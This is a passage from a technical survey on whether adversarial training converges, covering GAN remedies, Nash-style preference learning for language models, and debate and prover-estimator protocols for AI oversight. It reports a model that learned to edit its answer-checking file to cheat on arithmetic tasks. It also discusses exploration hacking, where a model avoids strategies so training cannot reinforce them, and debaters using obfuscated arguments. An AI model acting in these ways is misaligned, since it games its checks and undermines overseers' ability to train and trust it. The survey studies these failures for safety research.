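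The Dirac-GAN also helps to compare remedies that developers have used on much larger networks:

| Remedy | Mechanism | Near the Dirac-GAN's equilibrium | Larger experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | Pulls the discriminator's slope towards one | Does not converge | Successful in practice, which Mescheder and colleagues left unexplained |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, limiting the slope | Does not converge | BigGAN used it and still collapsed |
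| Two learning rates | Lets the discriminator learn faster | Does not converge without a penalty | Better FID when Fiez and Ratliff combined it with a penalty and weight averaging |
| Unrolling | Makes the generator anticipate the discriminator's response | Converges | Up to ten times as many digit combinations |
| Extragradient and optimistic steps | Correct each step using a trial or previous gradient | Converges | Higher Inception Score than ordinary Adam in one test |
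| Weight averaging | Uses a moving average of the generator's weights | The average stays close while the parameters cycle | Part of the BigGAN recipe |

WGAN-GP fails on the Dirac-GAN because the penalty drives the discriminator towards a slope of one even when the generator is already correct, so the generator keeps being pushed away. In the original Wasserstein GAN, which limits the slope without a penalty, the best discriminator jumps between the steepest allowed upward and downward slopes whenever θ changes sign, and a fixed number of updates is not enough to follow the jump.

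Spectral normalisation also prevents the Dirac-GAN's discriminator from becoming flat, because dividing a single weight by its absolute value always gives 1 or −1. It restricts larger networks less, and they can still fail. *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs* (2019) found that whenever a model with spectral normalisation suffered mode collapse, many singular values of the discriminator's weight matrices had dropped sharply. This correlation does not show which change causes the other.

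If the discriminator learns t times faster than the generator, the Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues are ±(√t/2)i, so their real parts are zero at every ratio. This is consistent with the theory of timescale separation, which requires the discriminator's objective to be curved at the solution, whereas here it is flat. Adding a penalty makes it curved, and a larger ratio can then speed up convergence. With γ = 0.1, raising t from 1 to 4 changes the real parts from −0.05 to −0.2. Fiez and Ratliff proved that, under common assumptions about GANs, a gradient penalty makes the equilibrium stable at any ratio. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they found that the best ratio depended on the strength of the penalty.

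Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues tested optimistic steps by building the correction into Adam and training a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10. Weight averaging, unlike the other remedies, does not affect the players' updates. Over a full cycle of the Dirac-GAN, θ averages zero, the correct output. BigGAN's moving average mostly reflects the last 10,000 or so steps, so it can smooth out fast cycles but not slower ones.

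### Tuning mattered more than the loss

By 2017, researchers had proposed many GAN losses, usually with evidence that each improved on earlier ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them, including the original loss, the −log D alternative, the Wasserstein loss and WGAN-GP, on four datasets. For each loss, it used the same network architecture and the same amount of computation to try random settings such as learning rates. Reproducing the experiments would take a single graphics processor almost seven years.

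With enough tuning and random restarts, most of the losses reached similar FIDs, and no alternative consistently beat the −log D loss from 2014. Results varied so much between runs that Lucic and colleagues recommended reporting the distribution of scores instead of the best one. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, still described GAN training as dependent on extensive tuning and "tricks".

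These results mean that a loss that appears to prevent non-convergence may simply have received more tuning. They do not rule out that some losses are better. The study used one architecture and predates R1, and its scores do not measure distance from equilibrium. Lucic and colleagues point out that a GAN that stored its training images would get a perfect FID, and one that produced a single image per class could get a perfect Inception Score.

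### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argued that a better loss removes the need for most of the tricks. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises, the average of

f(D(G(z)) − D(x))

where f is the same function as in the Dirac-GAN. With an ordinary loss, a single boundary may separate all the real images from the generated ones. The generator can then succeed by moving its images just past the boundary, even if they all look alike. The relativistic loss makes this harder because the discriminator compares generated images with many different real ones. Earlier research had proved that the ordinary loss has exponentially many local minima of this kind and the relativistic loss has none. But Huang and colleagues proved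 that gradient descent on the relativistic loss does not always converge without a penalty.

They tested both losses on StackedMNIST, with R1 alone and with R1 and R2 together:

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | diverged | stable, 693 of 1,000 combinations |
| Relativistic | diverged | stable, all 1,000 combinations |

This small experiment separates the two kinds of failure unusually well. Adding R2 fixed the training dynamics under either loss, and changing the loss then recovered the missing combinations.

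Training with R1 alone diverged, even though Huang and colleagues had proved that R1 gives the relativistic loss local convergence. Varying its strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The theorem assumes that training starts near the equilibrium, but real training starts far from it, where a discriminator can be flat on real images and extremely steep on generated ones. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded.

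Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator. Removing its special features raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and a modern network architecture lowered it further to 7.05. The loss directly accounts for only a small part of the improvement, though Huang and colleagues credit it with making training stable enough to change the architecture. After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 resolution, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the network, compared with 2.23 for a diffusion model that needed 79 passes.

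Some other GANs have lower FIDs, but they use discriminators pretrained on ImageNet, which can improve the score without making the images look better to people. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

### Discriminators for diffusion and language models

Adversarial training is also still used as one component of other methods. Diffusion models are slow because they need many passes per image, so developers distil them by training a student model to generate images in one or a few passes. Some distillation methods add a discriminator to make the student's images sharper. The original diffusion model gives the student a second, fixed target, so training depends less on the adversarial game. Distillation does not always beat a well-trained GAN. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a one-pass distilled model scored 2.62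 on the ImageNet test, while R3GAN scored 2.09 (lower is better).

Language-model developers have returned to discriminators for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as style. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with reinforcement learning. They gave incorrect answers a reward of zero and correct answers a reward equal to a discriminator's estimated probability that a person had written them. The discriminator kept learning to distinguish the model's correct answers from human ones.

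In one task, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that checked its answers. Training on the automatic check alone led to cheating in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%. Cheating rose around step 30 and then fell almost to zero, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model. The "human" examples in this task came from another AI model, and a tenth of them also cheated.

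Damani and colleagues used several safeguards against the failures known from GANs:

- The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps.
- Half of its examples of the model's answers came from a random sample of the whole run, so that it would not forget old tricks. Fictitious play also has each player respond to its opponent's whole history.
- It stopped updating whenever its accuracy on the latest answers reached 80%. A near-perfect discriminator would give every answer a reward close to zero, leaving the model with little to learn from.

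Capping the discriminator's accuracy in this way is the opposite of timescale separation.

Training was also steadier when the discriminator received summaries of plot, style and tone instead of complete stories. With complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories oscillated widely. Damani and colleagues say that they reduced instability through engineering but did not eliminate it.

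GAD uses a discriminator to imitate a proprietary model, RARO trains a reasoning model against a critic without an automatic check, and GAR trains a theorem prover together with a model that writes problems for it.

### Which remedies developers adopted

The zero-centred gradient penalty is the clearest example of a theoretical remedy being adopted in practice. The StyleGAN models used one form of it, R1, and R3GAN uses two, R1 and R2. Weight averaging also became standard. BigGAN updated its discriminator twice per generator step, which is a mild form of timescale separation. R3GAN uses no momentum, partly because theory suggests that ordinary momentum can worsen GAN dynamics.

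Unrolling, the extragradient method and the optimistic method had less influence. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists extragradient among the practical methods for GANs, but neither BigGAN nor R3GAN uses it. Extra computation cannot be the only reason, because the optimistic method adds almost none and gradient penalties also need extra backward passes. Noise may be another reason, since it can stop extragradient from converging even when the objective is just xy.

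Developers chose these remedies because they improved images, but better images do not show that training has reached an equilibrium. The trained GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested were not at an equilibrium, so the success of GANs is weak evidence that adversarial training reaches one. The most effective remedy may also be hard to transfer to debate, because it relies on knowing that the discriminator should be flat at equilibrium. GAN designers can therefore penalise any slope, but designers of a debate do not know in advance what the debaters should say.

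## Preference games: theory and experiments with language models

Developers usually train language models on human preferences without a second player. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a score, r. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). The language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from its reference policy. Each stage has a single objective, so the rotation that destabilises games does not arise. But this only works if a single score can represent people's preferences, which is impossible when they form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

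### A cycle of three answers

Suppose a judge compares three answers to the same prompt and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9. No scores r can match these preferences, because they would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so they give each answer a 50% chance of winning any comparison. A small imbalance in the data makes one score higher than the others, and a model that maximises the score then always gives the highest-scoring answer. If that answer is A, a rival that always answers C beats the model 90% of the time.

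The same preferences define a zero-sum game in which two players each choose an answer and the judge picks the winner. Every answer wins half the time against an opponent who chooses among the three answers with equal probability, because (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose this way. If both players always answer A, each could gain 0.4 by switching to C, so exploitability, the sum of these gains, is 0.8.

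When a model plays against a copy of itself, both give answers A, B and C with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). Answer A beats the copy's answer with probability 0.5 + 0.4(p(B) − p(C)), and B and C follow the same pattern. Under multiplicative weights in continuous time, the logarithm of p(A) grows at the rate 0.4(p(B) − p(C)). The three growth rates sum to zero, so the product p(A)p(B)p(C) stays constant. The probabilities circle the equal mixture, with the model favouring A, then C, then B, then A again.

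With finite steps, the probabilities spiral outward from the equilibrium. For example, one step of size 1 takes probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.499, 0.226 and 0.276. Their product falls from 0.0313 to 0.0310, further below its equilibrium value of 0.0370.

Real cycles are probably weaker than this one. They can arise when people disagree, even if each person ranks the answers consistently. However, each person's ranking can match at most two of the cycle's three comparisons, so the three probabilities can average at most 2/3. A cycle with three probabilities of 0.9 would require people or a judge model with inconsistent preferences.

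*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a weak preference cycle affects training, in which three groups of nearly equal size disagree about three answers. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, reward-based training produces a model that gives the same answer every time. Making that group slightly larger than the others changes which answer the model gives, but hardly changes the equilibrium mixture.

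### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates how often people would prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In the version they analyse, one player chooses a policy π to maximise the following quantity and the other chooses π′ to minimise it:

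P(π beats π′) − c · KL(π, μ) + c · KL(π′, μ)

Here μ is the reference policy and c is the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps both players close to responses on which the preference model is accurate. It also gives the game exactly one equilibrium.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps with a step size h:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy, giving each response y a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−hc) · μ(y)^(hc).
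2. Estimate w(y), the probability that response y beats a response drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply the blend's probability of each response by e^(h·w(y)), then rescale the results to sum to one.

This example uses the three-answer game with the equal mixture as the reference policy, c = 0.1 and h = 1. Blending a current policy of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 with the reference gives 0.483, 0.259 and 0.259. The answers win against this blend with probabilities 0.5, 0.410 and 0.590, so the new policy is 0.482, 0.236 and 0.282. The product of the probabilities rises to 0.0321, so this step moves towards the equilibrium.

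Munos and colleagues proved that the last iterate converges. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the iterate's KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(c²(T + 1)). The divergence is therefore at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates when c = 0.1, and after about 8 million when c = 0.01. The bound does not depend on how small a probability the reference policy gives to any response, which matters because language models give almost every possible response a negligible probability.

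The proof treats the policy as a table in which the trainer can set the probability of every response separately, but a neural network has no such table. Sampling a whole response from the blend would also require a sum over all possible responses, so in practice the blending happens one token at a time, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*.

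### How other methods treat the last iterate

Most of the later methods use variants of one update:

new π(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−hc) · μ(y)^(hc) · e^(h·w(y))

They differ mainly in the opponent against which they measure w(y), and in whether the reference policy μ stays fixed.

**Guarantees for the average.** Swamy, Dann and colleagues proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that a preference game needs only one policy, playing against itself. One response's gain in a comparison is the other's loss, so two players that start with the same policy and follow the same update rule face the same losses and keep the same policy. The tabular form of their method, SPO, sets c = 0 and uses the current policy as the opponent. This is the multiplicative weights algorithm, so the guarantee covers the average policy. The practical version returns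 the policy that did best on validation data instead of the average policy.

Wu and colleagues adapted this update to language models as SPPO. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a small judge model estimates each one's win rate. Regression then shifts the logarithm of each response's probability by about h(w(y) − ½). The theoretical guarantee again applies to the average. *RSPO* (2025) reports that after several rounds SPPO can move far from the reference policy, to responses that the judge rates poorly. A variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), keeps the self-play game but adjusts each win margin for how similar the two responses are in meaning. Direct Nash Optimization, by Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), also converges on average in theory.

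Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use the full update with the current policy as the opponent. Their method, INPO, avoids estimating win rates by training on the difference between the log-probabilities of winning and losing responses. They proved that the divergence of the last iterate from the penalised equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/T, assuming that each response's probability stays within a constant factor of its probability under the fixed reference policy throughout training. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that INPO's developers did not verify this assumption, which is difficult to do.

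**A moving reference policy.** Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) to reach the equilibrium of the original game. MPO combines magnetic mirror descent with recentring, which makes the policy at the end of each stage the reference for the next. They proved that, for tabular policies, the last iterate converges to that equilibrium.

Unlike the proof, the implementation freezes the opponent as well as the reference policy during each stage. If a stage ran to completion, the new policy would be proportional to π(y) · e^(w(y)/c), with w(y) measured against the frozen policy. This is SPO's update with a step size of 1/c, and that update spirals outward in the three-answer game.

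Zhou and colleagues' method, EGPO, uses extragradient updates. Each update takes a trial step against the current policy, then takes the real step against the resulting trial policy. For tabular policies, the bound on the last iterate's divergence from the penalised equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − hc at each update. If the updates are noisy, an error proportional to the noise variance remains. With exact updates and a small enough penalty, the last iterate's exploitability in the original game falls below any chosen level.

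However, the step size must be at most 1/(2N + 1 + c), where N is the number of possible responses. With three possible responses, the step size can be about 0.14. A typical language model has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so the guaranteed progress per step is practically zero. The exact method also samples uniformly from all possible responses. The language-model version approximates this by sampling from the current model more randomly than usual.

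**Neural-network weights.** Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues analysed gradient steps on a policy's parameters in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), under conditions that rule out poor local optima. They began with plain self-play, in which the model takes policy-gradient steps against its current self, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. This is equivalent to an existing method called online IPO. They proved that the last iterate converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. By the formulas in their appendix, a policy with one weight per response fails this condition at every penalty strength up to 1. They tried strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 in their language-model experiments.

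They leave open whether the condition is necessary for self-play to converge or only for the proof. The three-answer game suggests that convergence does not always require it. With an equal mixture as the reference, one step of the general update multiplies the squared distance from a nearby equilibrium by about (1 − hc)² + 0.053h². Self-play therefore spirals inward for any positive penalty c if the step size h is small enough. For c = 0.01, h must be below about 0.37.

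Tiapkin and colleagues removed the condition by adding a second penalty and recentring it on each solution that self-play finds. They proved that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the game that has only the original penalty. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the model's weights as the centre.

### What the language-model experiments measured

The main experiments measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's responses to a rival's. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks on which an AI judge compares a model with a fixed rival. "Initial model" means the model before preference training.

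| Method | Model trained | Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Summarisation model | Initial model; plain self-play | 98%; 59% |
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct; Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.5%; 38.8% |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Orca-2.5, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33%, up from 7% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0; Arena-Hard | 42.6%; 37.8% |
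| MPO | Gemma-2B | Initial model on safety questions | 79.5%, with 10.9% ties |
| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | Initial model; Nash-MD; MPO | 77%; 53–56%; 51–53% |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Initial model; online IPO | 94%; 56% |

These results show that the methods improve language models, but the improvement may not come from approaching an equilibrium. Rosset and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to judge the training comparisons and to supply some of the responses, so their 26-point gain came partly from learning from a stronger model.

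A win rate against a fixed rival is also a poor test of convergence. The three-answer game can be extended with a fourth answer, D, which loses to each of A, B and C 95% of the time. A model that answered D before training and always answers A afterwards beats its earlier self 95% of the time. The equilibrium mixture would have the same win rate against D, but the trained model still loses to C 90% of the time.

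Munos and colleagues found a similar pattern in their summarisation experiment, which used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Plain self-play and the best version of Nash-MD each beat the initial model about 98% of the time, but Nash-MD won 59% of its comparisons with self-play. They also trained a model solely to beat the initial one. It did so 94% of the time, less often than any other trained model, and lost to self-play in 79% of comparisons.

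Comparisons between trained models provide a lower bound on exploitability. If both players used the self-play model, either could raise its win rate from 50% to 59% by switching to the Nash-MD model. This is weak evidence about how the methods compare in general, because Munos and colleagues intended the experiment as an illustration and did not tune each method separately.

Judges add further uncertainty. In the Nash Prox experiment, the judge's verdict changed in about 40% of comparisons when the two responses appeared in the opposite order. Tiapkin and colleagues excluded those comparisons, but counting them as ties would reduce Nash Prox's 56% win rate against online IPO to about 54%.

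The direct measurements of exploitability come from small games. Wang and colleagues found that, in the three-card game Kuhn poker, the last iterates of standard reinforcement learning methods stayed far from equilibrium. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with tabular policies, EGPO's exploitability in the penalised game fell geometrically, as their theorem predicts.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained small networks on games with 100 options, and Nash Prox reached the lowest exploitability. With every other method, exploitability sometimes rose during training. They take this as evidence that plain self-play needs a strong penalty, but exploitability can also rise temporarily when a method is converging, as it does under extragradient on matching pennies.

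### Do language models cycle in self-play?

The clearest example of a neural network cycling in a preference game comes from a simulated four-legged robot. Swamy and colleagues scored the robot by where it finished on a flat surface. Each finishing position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the judge preferred positions farther from the centre. During training, the robot's finishing position moved in full circles. Its average behaviour matched what the researchers expected of the equilibrium, but its behaviour at any one time did not. This shows that a neural network can cycle in practice, at least when the preference is designed to be strongly cyclic.

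The evidence that preferences are cyclic enough to matter for language models is weak. Munos and colleagues' results contain a cycle, but its margins are so small that they may be noise. An averaged self-play model beat a reward-trained model in 51.0% of comparisons, the reward-trained model beat the plain self-play model in 51.1%, and the plain self-play model beat the averaged model in 51.2%.

Zhou and colleagues call the preferences they observed "non-transitive" because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but won less often against the initial model. A single score for each model could not reproduce those win rates exactly, but they do not form a cycle. EGPO beat MPO, MPO beat Nash-MD, and all three beat the initial model.

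One result from Tiapkin and colleagues suggests that preference cycles had little influence on their language model. Online DPO, which assumes that a single score explains all preferences, diverged in their 100-option games. On the language model, it beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, even though online IPO is designed for cyclic preferences. The preferences in that experiment may have been close to a consistent ranking, in which case the equilibrium would favour the best responses.

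Some runs were also too short to reveal a cycle. Wang and colleagues trained for three rounds on safety and four on general ability. In the three-answer game, even a model that switched completely to its best response in every round would need three rounds to complete one cycle. Their safety scores improved in every round, but they describe safety as a single, well-defined dimension, where cyclic preferences are less likely.

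A better test would be to save the model after every round and compare each version with all the earlier ones. If training were cycling, some later versions would lose to much earlier ones. Another check would be to train a new opponent against the frozen final model.

### One shared policy and two different roles

Preference games are easier to study than most adversarial training because they are symmetric. Both players choose from the same responses, so one policy can play both sides, and each side wins half the time at equilibrium. In a game without a penalty, a policy is therefore not at equilibrium if any rival beats it more than half the time.

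A prover and a verifier have different tasks and payoffs, so the argument that two players stay identical does not apply to them. Developers also do not usually know what success rate to expect at equilibrium. If a prover persuades the verifier 60% of the time, they cannot tell from that number alone whether either player could do better.

A developer can make any zero-sum game symmetric by training one policy for both roles and assigning the roles at random. Guarantees like those of Swamy and colleagues then apply to the combined policy, but only on average and only if the developer can adjust the probability of every strategy. This construction does not help with prover-verifier games that are not zero-sum.

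Debaters also reply to each other, whereas the players in these preference games respond to the prompt independently. The convergence proofs for penalised preference games therefore do not cover debate. In debate, a penalty for departing from a reference policy can stop the game from being equivalent to a zero-sum game.

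## What the guarantees for debate and prover-verifier games assume about training

A theorem about equilibria applies to a trained model only if training reaches an equilibrium. The most detailed argument that it does is the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which concerns an AI research agent that a company trains by debate and uses internally. Its first key claim, that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, rests on three subclaims:

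1. Some pair of models with realistic computing power is at such an equilibrium.
2. Training has converged to a local equilibrium.
3. That local equilibrium is an approximate global one.

Buhl and colleagues would accept only a mathematical proof as evidence that efficient players exist. They suggest assessing local convergence by checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable.

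The step from a local to a global equilibrium has the least support. Buhl and colleagues note that tabular Stackelberg games, in which each player picks from a finite list of strategies, can be solved in linear time. They offer this as "weak evidence" that training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time, but acknowledge that debate is not tabular. They also worry that a model may know things through heuristics but be able to defend them only with enormous trees of argument.

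Buhl and colleagues guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. They call this "mostly a hunch", and they have no good evidence that gradient descent will avoid poor local optima. No one yet knows how to guarantee that a model is not exploration hacking. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques, and they list whether training reliably reaches equilibrium as an open question. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, one of them said that answering this question will take empirical evidence.

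### Why a flat win rate is weak evidence

Diminishing returns do not establish even local convergence. Suppose the players in matching pennies circle the equilibrium, with each probability of heads moving between 0.1 and 0.9. The matcher's win rate swings between 34% and 66% twice per cycle, so its average over whole cycles stays at 50%, even though exploitability never falls below 0.8. If a single model plays both sides of a symmetric game, its win rate against itself is 50% throughout training.

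A win rate can also be flat because one player has stopped testing the other. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question and two possible answers, in which a proposer defends its answer with one of two arguments. One argument makes the judge give the correct answer whatever the responder says, while the other makes the judge adopt the responder's answer. The proposer keeps the same answer and argument until it loses, then tries another combination.

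Suppose the responder always repeats the proposer's answer. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and it then wins every round with the wrong answer. On average, the proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds, however long training lasts, but is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

This responder could win by contradicting the proposer, so the pair is not at equilibrium. Rewarding the responder for winning would normally correct its behaviour, but only if it sometimes contradicted the proposer. A responder that was exploration hacking might never do so.

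Daskalakis and Panageas proved that even when the parameters stop moving, they may be at a point where one player would gain from a small change. Training may also plateau well below the best achievable result. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy under debate training levelled off below what training on the correct answers achieved, and they do not know why.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a more informative test, which is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. The test works better when the player being trained is the follower than when it is the leader. If the prover leads and the estimator responds, training a new prover against a frozen estimator is misleading, because the real estimator would adapt. A fair test has to let the estimator adapt to each new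 prover, which amounts to repeating the original training.

### From a payoff table to network weights

A tabular Stackelberg game can be solved in time linear in the size of its payoff table. The solver finds the follower's best reply to each strategy the leader could commit to, then picks the strategy that gives the leader the best result. The table for debate is too large to search this way. If each player chooses a single message of 1,000 bits, each has about 10³⁰¹ options, and there are even more debating strategies than messages because a strategy has to specify a reply to every possible transcript.

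Gradient training adjusts network weights instead of writing out the table, but it loses the tabular guarantee. Buhl and colleagues define their equilibrium over weights or policies, and for network weights the PPAD-hardness results make a general guarantee of efficient convergence unlikely. The tractability of the tabular case shows that leader-follower games are not inherently hard, but it gives little reason to expect gradient descent to solve this one.

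### Why the prover leads in prover-estimator debate

The safety case relies on a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are flawed but neither can find the flaw in. For example, a debater might argue that a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and asserting that no range contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but finding the false assertion requires factoring the number.

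The protocol lets the opponent express uncertainty instead of having to locate the flaw:

1. A prover answers the question, and an estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's latest probability is too high or too low, then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. The prover gains if these imply an error in the direction it predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite.
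4. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next. After d rounds of splitting, human judgement settles the last one.

The proof requires the prover to commit to a strategy first. An honest prover can do this safely because its strategy succeeds against any estimator, whereas a good estimator depends on the prover it faces. The proof builds such an estimator by starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers and looking for a test, computed by querying the prover, that can distinguish these estimates from the truth. A gradient step then makes the test less effective. After a number of steps proportional to 2^q/δ², no such test has an advantage of δ or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as playing the prover against itself.

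Nobody could train an estimator this way, because each step uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the algorithm "cannot be run". The construction proves that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, which supports the safety case's subclaim about efficient players, but it does not show that training on debate rewards would find one.

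To approximate the leader-follower order, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for every prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against a near-best response. Fiez and Ratliff's theorem supports this approach, called timescale separation, only near a solution and only if the follower has no flat directions. The advice also applies only to protocols in which the prover leads. UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes the question of how well safety proposals hold up under different equilibrium concepts.

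### What the corrected bounds require

The July 2026 revision of the protocol paper corrects an error in its main theorem. The error was in the definition of stability, which limits how much an argument may depend on small errors in its subclaims. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong instead of conditional probabilities. A decomposition is now ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe.

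Suppose a claim is true if at least four of six studies support it, and exactly four do. If one of those four is flawed, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each has a 25% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4.

With a ρ-stable decomposition whose subclaims the prover can answer, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. Against any prover, some estimator of limited size can hold its average payoff to that amount times its share of correct answers, plus a small error η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, provided that each player is within

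ε/ρ^(d+1)

of its best achievable payoff. Take ρ = 4, five rounds of splitting and ε = 0.01, which guarantees more than 95% correct answers. The tolerance is then 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024, on a scale where the last round alone can pay up to 1. The theorem also requires stable decompositions and answerable subclaims on all but about 2.4 questions per million.

At that scale, a developer can learn almost nothing from a reward curve that looks flat. The guaranteed payoff for complete honesty is about 0.00024. If neither player knows whether the final subclaim is true, the last-round reward is randomly plus or minus 0.5, and reducing the noise in the average to 0.00024 takes about 4.2 million debates. Measuring the average payoff to within the theorem's tolerance would take about 42 billion.

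Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that a useful training signal appears after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d. This estimate is reasonable if a flaw shows up as a rare but large loss. If the signal is a small shift in a noisy average, the number of debates needed grows as ρ^(2d).

The estimator's size is also a problem. With six subclaims per split, its worst-case upper bound is about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per bit of the question, ignoring a constant factor. A trained estimator might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that a practical one exists.

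Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is already close to its best response, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a weak estimator. The payoff therefore cannot be used to test for convergence.

### Making honesty a dominant strategy

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), depends less on a particular equilibrium because it makes honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. One debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The other can win at once by showing that the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. It doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, and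 its strategy doesn't depend on how the first debater behaves.

Their paper asserts that training for dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable than training for Stackelberg equilibria, but offers no experiment or convergence proof. The claim is plausible, because players cannot keep cycling through strategies in response to each other if each one's best strategy stays fixed. However, a debater does just as well by lying as by being honest if its opponent never catches the lies, so it has an incentive to be honest only once the opponent is competent.

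Even then, the incentive can be weak. A single debate is only guaranteed to catch a false answer with probability 1/ρ^d, which is 1 in 1,024 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. At that rate, catching it with 95% probability may take about 3,070 debates. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better.

### Regret minimisation with best-response oracles

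*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces gradient steps with oracles rather than proving that the steps converge. It assumes that each player has an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to everything the opponent has played so far, as in fictitious play. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm with an oracle for exact best responses can avoid regret that grows with the square root of the number of possible messages.

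Adding random noise to each message's past total before choosing the best one solves this problem. Total regret over T rounds is at most proportional to √(T ln N). For messages of 1,000 bits, ln N is only about 693, so average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds, ignoring the constant factor. If both debaters follow this rule in a zero-sum debate, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also give a method for games that are not zero-sum. With that method, play over time approaches a correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution in which the players' choices may depend on each other.

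The guarantee does not cover the last iterate, and it counts each oracle call as one unit of time. For language models, a call would mean training a model to be the best possible opponent to a whole history of debaters. This is a single-player problem, so it avoids cycling, but training can still stop at a poor local optimum. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) removes the dependence on N when a small hidden set of actions beats all the others, but leaves a version for language models to future work.

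Chen and colleagues tested whether noise improves debate, using 100 reading-comprehension questions and GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. The judge was right more often when they added noise to its reported probabilities and sampled the debaters' words more randomly, but the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test). No model's weights changed during the debates, so the result is not evidence about convergence.

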